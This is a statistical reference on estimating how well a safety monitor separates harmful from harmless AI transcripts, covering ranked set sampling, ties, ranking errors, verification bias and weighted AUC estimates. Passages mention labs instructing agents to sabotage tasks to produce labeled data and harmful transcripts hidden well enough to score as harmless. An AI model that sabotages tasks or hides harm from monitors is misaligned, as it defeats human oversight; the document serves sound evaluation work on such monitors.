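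The method gives weights to only one of the two groups. A further simulation compared weighting one group with weighting the other, using 40 harmful measurements, set size 2, perfect ranking and an AUC of 0.8. Each row of the table comes from 1,000 samples.

| Harmless measurements | Weights on harmful: length | Coverage | Weights on harmless: length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.176 | 94.2% | 0.187 | 94.8% |
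| 100 | 0.168 | 95.0% | 0.187 | 96.6% |
| 200 | 0.164 | 94.5% | 0.186 | 96.3% |

Putting the weights on the harmful group gave shorter intervals throughout. Moon and colleagues recommend weighting the diseased group because it is usually smaller. Taking five times as many harmless measurements shortened the interval by only 7%, because the 40 harmful measurements still accounted for most of the uncertainty.

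In the master's thesis *Kernel-based Empirical Likelihood Inference for the Area under the ROC Curve*, Ayodele (2021) developed empirical likelihood and jackknife empirical likelihood intervals for balanced ranked sets and for multistage designs, which repeat the ranking before any measurement. These methods improved AUC estimation in the thesis's simulations.

### Diabetes and kidney disease

Moon and colleagues also drew repeated samples from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) for 2009–2010. They treated its 10,000 records as the whole population, so they knew the true AUC. Their score was body mass index, which separated people with diabetes from people without it with an AUC of 0.73. (The records include duplicates, and Moon and Ahn later counted 6,779 different people in the same data, but all the methods sampled from the same records.)

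The researchers ranked people either by body weight or by cholesterol. Body weight correlated strongly with body mass index, at 0.90 among people without diabetes and 0.88 among people with it. Cholesterol correlated weakly with it, at −0.29 and −0.27. The negative sign doesn't matter in a balanced design, because it only reverses the order of the ranks. The samples had 20 to 80 people per group, in sets of two or four, and the researchers repeated each setting 5,000 times.

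Ranking by weight gave clearly shorter intervals than simple random sampling, with similar coverage. Ranking by cholesterol gave slightly shorter ones. The normal model for a mean predicts a reduction of only 1–2% at correlations this low, so a lab would have little reason to pay for a ranker of that quality. The kernel intervals were the shortest with either ranker and had the lowest coverage.

From these results, Moon and colleagues conclude that ranked sets with empirical likelihood are a better strategy than simple random sampling, however good or bad the ranking is. That is reasonable for balanced designs if ranking is free. Their simulations of unbalanced designs assumed perfect ranking, so they don't support the conclusion for those designs when the ranking is poor.

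A second test used 3,051 people with diabetes from the 2009–2018 surveys. The score was an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, the condition was chronic kidney disease, and the ranker was age. The AUC was 0.757. Age correlated with the score at 0.63 among people without kidney disease and 0.51 among those with it. Ranking by age again shortened the intervals.

This example is a fair test of the statistics but an odd use of the sampling design, because forming the two groups requires the same blood measurement that ranking is supposed to save. The researchers counted people as having kidney disease if their filtration estimate was below 60 or a urine test exceeded a limit. When scores really are hard to obtain, the labels have to come from another source, as when a lab labels a run as sabotage because it instructed the agent to sabotage the task.

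### The glucose test in generalRSS

Moon and Ahn's 2025 R package *generalRSS* has a function for the method that returns the AUC estimate, a confidence interval and a test of any proposed AUC. Their demonstration uses the design described earlier, in which fasting blood sugar is the score, diabetes status is the label, and a blood test that needs no fasting is the ranker. In the full data, the AUC is 0.886.

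They compared three ways of choosing 30 people with diabetes and 30 without, using sets of three for the ranked designs. In the balanced design, they measured ten people at each rank in each group. In the unbalanced design, they measured 15, 10 and 5 people at the lowest, middle and highest ranks among those with diabetes, and 5, 10 and 15 among those without. This puts more measurements where the two groups overlap. The averages come from 500 repetitions.

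| Design | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 0.930 | 0.181 |
| Balanced ranked sets | 0.930 | 0.175 |
| Unbalanced ranked sets | 0.934 | 0.171 |

The balanced design shortened the interval by about 3% and the unbalanced design by about 6%. Since interval length is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, a random sample would need about 32 people per group to match the balanced design's 30, and about 34 to match the unbalanced design's 30. To save those two or four fasting tests per group, the researchers would need to give the easier test to 90 people in each group. The differences in coverage are too small to interpret at this number of repetitions, because chance alone can shift each figure by about two percentage points.

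Over the 500 repetitions, the unbalanced design shortened the interval by an average of 2% compared with the balanced design. The reduction was much larger, 14%, in the single pair of samples that Moon and Ahn print as a demonstration, where the interval length was 0.159 for the balanced design and 0.136 for the unbalanced one.

Imperfect ranking is a likely reason for the small gain. In the exponential model, perfect ranking with set size 3 would shorten the interval by about 17% at this AUC. The overall correlation of 0.81 between the two blood tests may overstate how well the easier test ranks people within each group. The shape of the real distributions may also affect the gain, so the comparison with the exponential model is rough.

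The same package did much better on an easier problem. Moon and Ahn estimated average body mass index from about 27 people, ranked in sets of three by body weight. The ranked set intervals had an average length of 4.67, which is 21% shorter than the 5.93 for simple random samples of the same size. Weight and body mass index had a correlation of 0.90, for which the normal model predicts a 22% reduction when estimating a mean. Ranked sets can therefore come close to their theoretical gain on real data when the ranker is good.

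In the April 2025 documentation, the AUC function's source file, *R/rss.AUC.test.R*, uses the published scale factor for unbalanced designs, without the correction for unequal strata. The function checks that the significance level lies between 0 and 1 but doesn't otherwise use it, so asking for a 90% interval gives the same result as asking for a 95% interval. If every harmful score is above every harmless one, the estimated variance is zero and the function can't produce an interval.

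The code also gives a tied pair a full point, whereas the paper it implements, by Moon and colleagues, gives it none. For the dozen transcripts with one tied pair, the code's rule would give an AUC of 0.844 and the paper's 0.813, while the correct value is 0.828. The difference is negligible for finely graded scores but can be large when an expert rates transcripts on a five-point scale.

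## Ties, ranking errors and AUC values close to one: work from 2012 to 2026

Two transcripts can tie in a ranked set study because the ranker cannot tell which one is more suspicious or because the expert gives both the same rating. Ties in the ranking make the AUC estimate somewhat less precise, while ties in the ratings can shift the estimate itself if the analyst gives them the wrong credit.

### Ties in the ranker

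Standard ranked set sampling requires the ranker to fully order every set. This is hard for a small model that scores transcripts from 1 to 10, because it will often give the same score to two transcripts in a set of three. In 2012 Frey proposed letting the ranker declare any number of ties, which leaves the sets partially ordered.

A study can still choose at random which of the tied units to measure, as long as it records the tie. The analysis can then split the measurement between strata, so that a unit tied for the lowest and middle ranks counts as half a measurement in each.

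Suppose a variable is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the set size is 2, and the ranker can only tell whether a unit is above or below the midpoint. Half of the sets will then have ties. If the analyst breaks the ties by coin flip and then ignores them, the relative efficiency is 1.23. Splitting the tied measurements raises it to 1.49 in large samples, almost the 1.5 that perfect ranking would give. By chance, ties can be more or less common in sets where the lower unit is to be measured than in sets where the higher one is. Splitting halves the error that this imbalance causes in the estimate. The placement values of a useless monitor are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the same figures apply to its AUC.

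*Estimating the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* (2021) develops six estimators of the AUC from partially ordered sets, only some of which use the ties. Using the ties made the estimates more efficient in simulations and in a test on US health survey data.

Any rule for settling ties keeps a balanced estimate unbiased if the sets are random and the rule ignores which rank is due for measurement. A coin flip meets the second condition, and so does the simulation code in Moon and Ahn's package (*R/rss.simulation.R*), which puts the unit listed first in the lower rank. A person who knows which rank is due could unintentionally let it affect how they settle ties. They might put the shorter of two tied transcripts lowest when the lowest is due, and highest when the highest is due, to save the expert some reading. Short transcripts would then be over-represented in every stratum.

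### Ties in the ratings

A useless monitor might give each transcript one of five scores, each with probability 1/5, whether or not the transcript is harmful. A harmful and a harmless transcript would then tie in 20% of pairs, and the harmful one would score higher in 40%. An estimate that counts only strict wins would therefore give an AUC of 0.40, and one that counts ties as full wins would give 0.60. Counting each tie as half a win gives the correct value of 0.50.

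Moon and colleagues count ties as zero, which makes no difference for the continuous measurements they assume. For coarse scores, the treatment of ties affects the position and length of the interval. The table compares the useless monitor with a good expert who gives harmful transcripts ratings of 1 to 5 with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%. For harmless transcripts, the expert's probabilities are in the reverse order. The standard errors are for simple random samples of 100 transcripts per group.

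| Credit for a tie | Useless monitor: AUC | Standard error | Good expert: AUC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.78 | 0.034 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.84 | 0.028 |
| Full | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.90 | 0.021 |

For the useless monitor, the rule moves the interval without changing its length. A typical 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 0.48 with no credit and from 0.52 to 0.68 with full credit. A reader would conclude from the first that the monitor is worse than chance, and from the second that it works. For the good expert, full credit makes the interval too high and too narrow. A larger sample makes this worse, because the interval shrinks around the wrong number.

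Half credit for ties also changes how high an empirical likelihood interval can extend, because the interval can't go above the largest placement value. For the useless monitor, that value is 0.8 with no credit and 0.9 with half credit.

The argument for the scaled chi-square result also works when ties get half credit instead of none, provided the analyst uses half credit for the placement values and for both groups' variances. The strict comparison appears in three places in *R/rss.AUC.test.R*, and all three would need to change. The package's *NEWS* on R-universe lists changes in version 0.2.0 to the sampling functions, documentation and examples, but none to the AUC function.

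A user who doesn't want to edit the code can add a random number to every score, too small to change the order of any two different scores. Each tied pair then has an even chance of counting as a win, so the estimate is correct on average. This increases the standard error by only 2–3% in these two examples. The user can also use the smoothed comparison that CRAN's *Package {emplikAUC}* uses for simple random samples. A symmetric smoothing rule gives a tie exactly half a point, but it also gives partial credit to pairs with nearly equal scores.

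### Ranking errors that bias the estimate

In a balanced design, a poor ranker only reduces precision, whether the estimate is of an AUC or a mean. This no longer holds if the ranker changes at the wrong moment, the analyst omits the stratum weights, or the analysis assumes perfect ranks.

A lab might replace its small model with a newer version halfway through a study. If each version ranks complete cycles of a balanced design, the estimate stays unbiased, because every cycle is unbiased by itself. The estimated standard error will be slightly too large, since each stratum mixes units from two distributions.

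Unbalanced designs are more vulnerable to a change of ranker. In the procedure that Moon and Ahn describe, a rank drops out once it has its planned number of measurements. Suppose a lab plans to measure 15 harmful transcripts at the lowest rank, 10 at the middle and 5 at the highest. The first five cycles cover all three ranks, the next five cover the lower two, and the last five cover only the lowest. A change of ranker after the fifth cycle affects 10 of the 15 measurements at the lowest rank, 5 of the 10 at the middle and none at the highest.

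In the exponential model with an AUC of 0.85, the mean placement values of the three strata are 0.654, 0.910 and 0.986 under perfect ranking. If the replacement ranker orders transcripts at random, the lowest stratum's mean rises to 0.785 and the middle stratum's falls to 0.880. The estimate then centers on 0.884 instead of 0.850. The lab can prevent this by measuring the 30 planned units in random order, so that a change of ranker affects each stratum in about the same proportion.

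Omitting the stratum weights can cause a larger error. Moon and Ahn's unbalanced design, with 15, 10 and 5 measurements in one group and 5, 10 and 15 in the other, oversamples harmful transcripts that look harmless and harmless ones that look harmful. If an analyst pools the data and counts pairs as if the samples were random, the estimate in the same model centers on 0.75. The size of this error depends on how good the ranker was, so the analyst can't correct it later without a record of each measured unit's rank.

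Some methods require perfect ranking. *Area under the ROC curve estimation based on ranked set sampling* assumes that scores in both groups follow a generalized logistic distribution, which can be skewed in either direction. Its likelihood also assumes that the unit judged lowest in a set is truly the lowest. The paper estimates the parameters by maximizing this likelihood with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidate solutions.

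The effect of ranking errors on this kind of likelihood is easiest to work out for normal scores. With perfect ranking and set size 2, units judged lower and higher should have clearly different averages. If the ranker orders units at random, the two strata have the same distribution, and each is more spread out than it would be under perfect ranking. In large samples, the fitted standard deviation is then about 27% too large, so the groups appear to overlap more than they do, and a true AUC of 0.85 is estimated as about 0.79. The paper also tests its own estimators under imperfect ranking.

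Other methods estimate the AUC correctly but use a standard error that assumes perfect ranking. The bootstrap that sorts simulated sets is one example. When the monitor is no better than chance and the ranker orders outputs at random, a nominal 95% interval from these methods has about 89% coverage with set size 2 and 74% with set size 5. Moon and colleagues' interval avoids this problem because it estimates the variance within each judged rank from the data.

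### How poor the simulated rankers were

The May 2022 revision by Moon and colleagues still contains the error in the ranker formula, which makes the actual correlation about 0.81 when the nominal $\rho$ is 0.7. A true correlation of 0.7 would reduce the gain from ranked set sampling but not eliminate it. For a mean with set size 4, the normal model predicts an interval 15% shorter than with simple random sampling at a correlation of 0.7, compared with 21% shorter at 0.81.

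The later package uses a correct formula. *R/rss.simulation.R* adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)/\rho^2}$ to scores whose standard deviation is 1, which gives a correlation of exactly $\rho$. But this code is separate from the paper's simulations, so it doesn't show which formula the simulations used.

The log-normal simulations are a harder test than the nominal 0.7 suggests. The diseased group's scores have a long right tail, and a few huge values account for most of the standard deviation. The other scores are close together relative to that standard deviation, so the noise easily reverses their order. With the printed formula, the ranker would put a diseased person at the 90th percentile above one at the 10th only 59% of the time. Ranking in that group is therefore close to random except for the extreme scores, even though the correlation is 0.81.

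### Where the information is when the AUC is high

Akbari Ghamsari, Zamanzade and Asadi (2024, *Using nomination sampling in estimating the area under the ROC curve*) note that standard methods based on simple random and ranked set samples become less efficient as the AUC approaches one. A monitor with an AUC of 0.95 gives the harmful transcript the higher score in nearly all pairs of one harmful and one harmless transcript. The uncertainty in the estimated AUC therefore comes from a few harmful transcripts with low scores and, to a lesser extent, a few harmless ones with high scores.

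The next table uses the exponential model with an AUC of 0.95, a set size of 3 and perfect ranking. The monitor orders each transcript correctly against some share of the other group, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of that share at each rank.

| Rank in the set | Harmful: mean | Harmful: standard deviation | Harmless: mean | Harmless: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
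| Lowest | 0.864 | 0.234 | 0.983 | 0.017 |
| Middle | 0.987 | 0.059 | 0.958 | 0.030 |
| Highest | 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.910 | 0.054 |

The highest of three harmful transcripts outscores practically every harmless one, so the expert's rating of it adds almost no information. The lowest might outscore all of the harmless ones or only half, so rating it is more informative. Among harmless transcripts, the highest is the more informative one. When the two groups are the same size, the harmful transcripts account for about nine tenths of the variance in this model, so they matter most when choosing a design.

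A lab that can pay for 30 ratings of harmful transcripts could divide them among the ranks in several ways. The efficiencies below are relative to simple random sampling in large samples, and cover the part of the variance that comes from the harmful transcripts.

| Measured at lowest, middle and highest rank | Perfect ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 15, 10, 5 | 1.73 | 0.82 |
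| 22, 6, 2 | 2.23 | 0.42 |
| 30, 0, 0 | 2.85 | biased |

The third row is close to Neyman allocation, with two measurements kept at the highest rank so that its variance can be estimated. It more than doubles the precision if the ranking is perfect, but more than doubles the variance if the ranker is useless. Moon and Ahn's milder allocation, in the second row, gains less when the ranking is perfect but loses much less in the worst case.

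These allocations also require a rough idea of the AUC in advance. For a useless monitor, perfect ranking gives a relative efficiency of 2 with the balanced design but only 1.67 with the allocation of 15, 10 and 5.

The single pair of samples in Moon and Ahn's 2026 article exaggerates the gain from an unbalanced design even more than their earlier pair did. The unbalanced sample's interval is 29% shorter than the balanced sample's. But the unbalanced sample also happened to give a higher AUC, 0.898 against 0.848, and higher estimates come with shorter intervals under any design. Hanley and McNeil's planning formula predicts a 17% shorter interval from the difference in AUC alone.

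### Nomination sampling and paired designs

The last row of the allocation table is an example of nomination sampling, in which the ranker picks one extreme unit from every set to be measured. When the AUC is high, the natural choice is the lowest-ranked harmful transcript and the highest-ranked harmless one.

The analyst can't average over the strata because the other ranks have no measurements, so the method works from the extreme scores. The lowest of three harmful scores is above 70 only if all three are, so the share of lowest scores above 70 is the cube of the share of all harmful scores above 70. Taking the cube root recovers the share for all harmful scores. Repeating this at every score gives the full distribution and therefore the AUC.

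Akbari Ghamsari and colleagues compared several estimators based on nomination sampling with their counterparts for simple random and ranked set samples. In their simulations, some of the new estimators were considerably more efficient when the AUC was close to one.

The cube root is correct only if the ranker finds the lowest of the three. If it picks at random, the measured scores already represent the whole group, and taking the cube root makes the harmful scores look much higher than they are. In the exponential model, a monitor with a true AUC of 0.95 would then appear to have an AUC of about 0.98. Overstating the AUC is dangerous in a safety evaluation, and the nominated scores alone wouldn't reveal the error. A design that keeps a few measurements at every rank has a lower best-case efficiency, but it doesn't assume that the ranker finds the lowest score.

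*Area under the ROC curve estimation based on ranked set sampling* also mentions a paired design, for which Abdallah proposed AUC estimators in 2023. Paired ranked set sampling measures two units from each set, typically one from each end of the order, so it needs half as many sets. Units in the same set tend to be alike, which reduces the gain in efficiency. With perfect ranking and a monitor that does no better than chance, pairs from sets of four give a relative efficiency of 1.67, compared with 2.5 for one measurement per set. Ordinary ranked sets of two, which require ranking as many units as the paired design, reach only 1.5. Pairing therefore helps when ranking takes a lot of work. It does little to concentrate measurements where they matter for a high AUC, because half of them go to the upper ranks.

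### Transformations

Mahdizadeh and Zamanzade (2022), in *On estimating the area under the ROC curve in ranked set sampling*, change the estimator instead of the design. Their first estimator assumes that both groups' scores are normal, in which case

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{harmful}}^2+\sigma_{\text{harmless}}^2}}\right).$$

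The other two first apply a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power chosen to bring them closer to a normal distribution. One then uses a parametric estimate and the other a kernel estimate. In simulations, the new estimators had advantages in specific situations, a more modest result than the one for nomination sampling.

*Area under the ROC curve estimation based on ranked set sampling* fits the generalized logistic distribution to avoid such transformations, partly because they make results harder to interpret. This objection is weak for the AUC, because applying the same increasing transformation to both groups' scores doesn't change it.

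The larger risk is that a smooth curve will hide the rare failures an audit is meant to find. Suppose harmless scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nine in ten harmful transcripts score around 5 with the same spread, and the rest are hidden so well that they score like harmless ones. The true AUC is 0.95. A normal curve fitted to all the harmful scores has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8, which gives an AUC of 0.985. A power transformation can straighten out a skewed distribution, but it can't merge two separate clusters. Counting pairs gives the right answer here without any model.

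### Perfect separation

When a good monitor is tested on a small sample, it often scores every harmful transcript above every harmless one. In the exponential model with an AUC of 0.95, this happens in about 25% of studies with ten transcripts per group and about 4% of studies with twenty.

When all the placement values are 1, the estimated variance is zero, so neither the normal nor the empirical likelihood interval is usable. With ranked sets, the scale factor $r$ becomes zero divided by zero. The code in *R/rss.AUC.test.R* warns about small samples and sets both ends of the interval to missing. It then normally stops with an error because it uses the scale factor, which it never calculated in this case.

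Ranked set sampling can give an estimated variance of zero even without perfect separation. Suppose a study uses set size 2 and measures two transcripts at each rank in both the harmful and harmless groups. The two lower-ranked harmful transcripts outscore both lower-ranked harmless ones but neither of the higher-ranked ones, and the two higher-ranked harmful transcripts outscore all the harmless ones. The estimated AUC is 0.75, but the estimated variance is zero because the placement values don't vary within any stratum. The formula requires at least two measurements per stratum, but two are too few for a reliable variance estimate.

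A lab can still put a lower limit on the AUC after perfect separation if it chose a threshold before seeing the scores. Suppose all 40 randomly chosen harmful transcripts score above the threshold and all 40 randomly chosen harmless ones score below it. An exact binomial calculation shows, with 97.5% confidence for each group, that at least 91% of all harmful transcripts are above the threshold and at least 91% of all harmless ones are below it. A harmful transcript above the threshold always outscores a harmless one below it, so the AUC is at least 0.91 × 0.91, or 0.83, with 95% confidence. With ten transcripts per group, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.48, which is below the AUC of 0.5 expected from a monitor that scores at random.

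The design affects how often this problem arises. In the exponential model with perfect ranking, ten harmful transcripts chosen at random have a 25% chance of being perfectly separated from ten random harmless ones. The chance falls to 3% if the lab instead takes ten sets of three harmful transcripts and rates the lowest in each set.

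## When the human label is the costly measurement: work since 1983

Doctors who evaluate a screening test face the same costly-label problem as auditors of a deployed monitor. Every patient has a test result, but only a biopsy or similar procedure shows who has the disease, and doctors mostly order one for patients who test positive.

### Verification bias

In 1983 Begg and Greenes called the resulting error verification bias and published a correction that researchers still use. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) illustrates the bias and the correction with an imaginary study of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The test detects 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors then verify the disease status of everyone who tested positive and a tenth of those who tested negative.

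| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 170 | 830 |
| Verified, disease present | 80 | 2 |
| Verified, disease absent | 90 | 81 |

Among the verified patients, the test caught 80 of 82 cases, so its sensitivity, the share of cases it detects, appears to be 98% when it is actually 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, appears to be 47% (81 of 171) when it is actually 90%.

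The correction scales each column back up to its full size. Doctors verified one in ten of the patients who tested negative, so the two cases they found there stand for 20. The corrected sensitivity is 80 out of 100, and the same step restores the specificity to 90%. In general,

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{P(\text{disease}\mid +)\,P(+)}{P(\text{disease}\mid +)\,P(+)+P(\text{disease}\mid -)\,P(-)}.$$

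The two disease rates come from the verified patients, and the shares of positive and negative results come from all the patients. The share of positive results that are true cases is 47% with or without the correction, so an audit that labels only a random sample of flagged transcripts can estimate how many alarms are false, but not how much harm the monitor misses.

The correction can be large. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a heart stress test. Doctors confirmed or ruled out coronary disease in 50 of the 80 patients who tested positive, but in only 28 of the 407 who tested negative. The test's estimated sensitivity falls from 74% among verified patients to 24% after correction, and its estimated specificity rises from 65% to 94%.

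That 24% depends on 28 patients being typical of 407. This assumption, called missing at random, means that among patients with the same recorded information, here the same test result, the choice of whom to verify is unrelated to the disease. The assumption fails if a doctor orders further tests because a patient looks ill. Without it, the 409 unverified patients could all be healthy or all be ill, and the sensitivity could be anything from 10% to 83%.

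Auditors can make the assumption true by using a random number generator to choose the transcripts within each range of scores. The assumption no longer holds if they skip transcripts that are long or hard to judge, since hidden harm may be more common in those.

### Weighting the AUC

A continuous score has many possible thresholds, and Alonzo and Pepe extended the correction to all of them in 2005. One of their methods weights each verified patient by the inverse of the probability of verification. With these inverse-probability weights, a transcript that had one chance in forty of being labeled counts as forty transcripts. Let $i$ run over the labeled harmful transcripts, $j$ over the labeled harmless ones, and let $h_{ij}$ be 1, ½ or 0 as in the Mann–Whitney count. The weighted estimate is

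$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}_w=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_i\,w_j\,h_{ij}}{\sum_i w_i\,\sum_j w_j}.$$

Two of their other methods use imputation. They fit a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts disease from the test result, and then put predicted probabilities in place of the missing diagnoses. A fourth method combines the approaches. If $\hat\rho_i$ is the predicted probability that transcript $i$ is harmful and $\pi_i$ its chance of being labeled, an unlabeled transcript contributes $\hat\rho_i$ to the count of harmful ones and a labeled one contributes

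$$\hat\rho_i+\frac{D_i-\hat\rho_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $D_i$ is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Alonzo recommends this estimator because it is doubly robust, meaning that it converges to the right answer if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are correct. In a planned audit the auditors set the selection probabilities themselves, so poor predictions can cost precision but can't make the estimate converge to the wrong number. Work since 2023 on saving human labels in AI evaluations uses automatic scores in a similar way.

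Double robustness isn't guaranteed when researchers don't control selection. Wu and Cook (2020), in *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models with interval-censored data*, studied arthritis patients whose disease status is known only from irregular clinic visits. Their weights depend on the disease model, so if that model is wrong, the weights are wrong too.

In 2006, Rotnitzky and colleagues proposed a doubly robust estimate of the AUC for cases where selection for verification may depend on the disease even after adjusting for all recorded data. The analyst chooses a number for how strongly the disease affects the odds of going unverified, with zero corresponding to missing at random. The data can't show which value is right, so it is sensible to report the AUC for a range of values. An audit built from transcripts that staff happened to escalate would need the same analysis.

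Inverse-probability weights also work in the costly-score problem. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* considers studies in which researchers know everyone's disease status but measure a blood marker only in a stratified subsample. It finds that ignoring the sampling plan can severely bias the AUC, and gives a weighted estimate with a variance formula. A planned design in which the test result determines the chance of verification is called test-result-dependent sampling. Auditors use it when they label more of the high-scoring transcripts.

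### A pool of 1,000 transcripts

In this invented pool, a monitor sorts 1,000 transcripts into three score bands, and the auditors can label 100 of them. They label every transcript in the high band and a random sample of the rest. All figures for this pool were calculated for this reference.

| Score band | Transcripts | Harmful | Labels | Weight per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
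| Middle | 150 | 6 | 30 | 5 |
| High | 50 | 30 | 50 | 1 |

Transcripts in the same band count as tied. A harmful transcript in the high band scores 950 points against the 960 harmless ones, one in the middle band scores 868, and one in the low band scores 398. The total is 35,300 points out of 38,400, so the true AUC is 0.919.

An analyst who ignores the sampling plan gets an AUC of about 0.84. The 20 harmless transcripts in the high band make up 2% of all harmless transcripts but 29% of the labeled ones, so the monitor appears to raise far more false alarms than it does.

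Weighting corrects this in large samples, but the audit has only 20 labels in the band that contains four harmful transcripts. The next table shows the weighted estimate when the middle band's count is estimated correctly, at six.

| Harmful transcripts found in the low band | Chance | Weighted AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 0.975 |
| One | 9.3% | 0.68 |
| Two | 0.3% | 0.58 |

No likely outcome is close to 0.919. Nine in ten audits find no harm in the low band and make the monitor look nearly perfect. If an audit finds one case, weighting counts it as 40, ten times the true number, and the monitor looks mediocre. Even averaged over all possible audits, the estimate is 0.95, because it is a ratio and weighting makes a ratio correct only in large samples.

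The standard confidence interval for a stratified sample can be much too narrow. Suppose an audit finds one harmful transcript in the middle band and none in the low band. The interval then runs from 0.960 to 0.995, because all 20 labels in the low band are identical, which makes the estimated variance there zero. In repeated audits of this pool, intervals calculated this way would contain the true AUC about 9% of the time.

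An exact calculation for the low band better reflects the uncertainty. If all 20 labeled transcripts are harmless, as many as 109 of the band's 800 transcripts could still be harmful at 95% confidence. With 109 harmful transcripts there and the other bands as in the table, the AUC would be about 0.55. A logistic regression fitted to all three bands would predict some harm in the low band even when the audit finds none, but the amount would come from the assumed shape of the curve.

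### The same problem in cancer screening

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same instability in simulated screening studies. They simulated 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease, and a test with a true AUC of 0.75. About 500 patients received the definitive procedure, and the chance of receiving it rose from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of test results to 34% in the highest.

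When they repeated the selection five times on the same patients, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. The number of cases found in the lower half of the test results ranged from zero to four, but that number alone doesn't explain the estimates. Two selections that each found two such cases gave AUCs of 0.550 and 0.690, and the one that found four gave 0.852. How low the cases scored probably matters more, because a case in the lowest tenth stands for about 170 patients, while one in the fifth tenth stands for about 24.

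They then ran 2,000 simulations for each of several plans.

| Patients verified | Which patients | Middle 95% of AUC estimates | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | mostly high results | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 30% | mostly high results | 0.677 to 0.813 | 89% |
| 60% | mostly high results | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 10% | nearly even | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | almost none of the lowest three tenths | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

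The last two rows are the most useful for planning an audit. About 500 verifications spread nearly evenly gave better estimates than 3,000 that left out the patients with the lowest results. The correction had little bias on average in most of these settings, so the problems are its variance and confidence intervals that don't reflect that variance.

Some published results have been just as fragile. In one prostate cancer screening study, 705 of 6,691 men had biopsies, and the corrected AUC for men under 60 was 0.86. Cronin and Vickers estimated, using simple assumptions, that one more cancer among the men with low results would have reduced it to 0.78. By contrast, in a heart study with 32 missed cases among its verified patients, the corrected sensitivity moved by only three percentage points when Cronin and Vickers changed that number to 25 or 40.

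### Ranked sets for a proportion

If a label is coded 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, its mean is the proportion of harmful transcripts. The theory of ranked set sampling for a mean therefore applies, and a balanced design gives an unbiased estimate of that proportion. The sampler still has to choose what to rank by, because a binary trait may not be visible. For example, no one can tell at a glance which of three people has diabetes.

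Chen, Stasny and Wolfe addressed this problem in 2005 by combining several easily measured variables in a logistic regression and ranking people by their predicted probability of having the condition. In their diabetes example, the variables were body mass index, weight and buttocks circumference. A monitor's score can rank transcripts without a new regression, because ranked set sampling uses only the order of the scores.

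Hatefi and Jafari Jozani (2014), in *Proportion estimation based on a partially rank ordered set sample*, point out that the regression needs a training sample with known diagnoses, which many studies lack. The regression also doesn't allow ties. Their data were breast tumours that a doctor had rated from 1 to 10 on nine visible features of the cells, where ties are common. Their method ranks the tumours separately by each feature, records ties as shared ranks, and averages the rankings, weighting each feature by its correlation with the diagnosis. It therefore needs training data too. In their tests it estimated the proportion of malignant tumours more precisely than simple random sampling or the regression method. Auditors with several monitors could combine the monitors' rankings this way, using correlations from an earlier audit.

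A balanced design gains little when the condition is rare, even if the ranking is perfect, meaning that every harmful transcript in a set ranks above every harmless one. With sets of five and 4% of transcripts harmful, the top-ranked transcript is harmful 18.5% of the time, the second 1.5%, and the other three almost never. Most of the labels therefore go to transcripts nearly certain to be harmless, and the relative efficiency is 1.16.

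Chen, Stasny and Wolfe (2006), in *Unbalanced Ranked Set Sampling for Estimating a Population Proportion*, showed that Neyman allocation is best for estimates that average the rank strata equally. In the same example, Neyman allocation puts 72% of the labels at the top rank and reaches a relative efficiency of 3.3. Their result assumes perfect ranking, in which case the overall proportion determines the proportion at every rank. The functions for proportions in Moon and Ahn's package make the same assumption, and the package's example ranks the units by the outcome the survey is meant to measure.

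Neyman allocation also requires a guess at the proportion the survey is meant to estimate. Kohlschmidt, Stasny and Wolfe (2012), in *Ranked Set Sampling for a Population Proportion*, tested how much a wrong allocation matters, using women's ages from a large US household survey. About 90% of the women were over 23. With sets of three ranked by actual age, the best allocation took 69%, 26% and 5% of 200 measurements from the lowest, middle and highest ranks. The unbalanced design still outperformed both balanced ranked sets and simple random sampling when about 30 measurements were moved between ranks. For a trait that 10% of people have, the percentages are reversed.

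### Ranked sets from a mixed pool

Auditors could also use ranked sets from the whole pool to estimate the AUC, working with whatever harmful and harmless transcripts turned up.

If the design is balanced, the ordinary Mann–Whitney estimate is consistent, meaning it converges to the true AUC as the number of labels grows. By the lottery argument for the mean, the measured transcript is equally likely to be any member of its set. The labeled sample's mix of harmful and harmless transcripts in every score band therefore converges to the pool's, and the AUC depends only on that mix. The estimate isn't exactly unbiased, because the numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts in the labeled sample are random.

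In a small pool, the auditors should also set aside every transcript they have ranked, including the ones they didn't label. *Design-based estimators of distribution function in ranked set sampling with an application* (Sevil and Yildiz, 2022) compares rules for returning units to the pool. Only this rule gives every unit the same chance of being measured. It limits the sample size, since 100 labels with sets of five use up 500 transcripts.

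An unbalanced design makes the chance of being labeled depend on the score, so the estimate needs inverse-probability weights. Suppose auditors draw 100 sets of two from the pool of 1,000 and label the lower transcript in 25 sets and the higher one in 75. A transcript with a share $u$ of the pool below it has a chance of being labeled of about

$$\pi(u)=\frac{2}{1000}\,\big[\,25\,(1-u)+75\,u\,\big].$$

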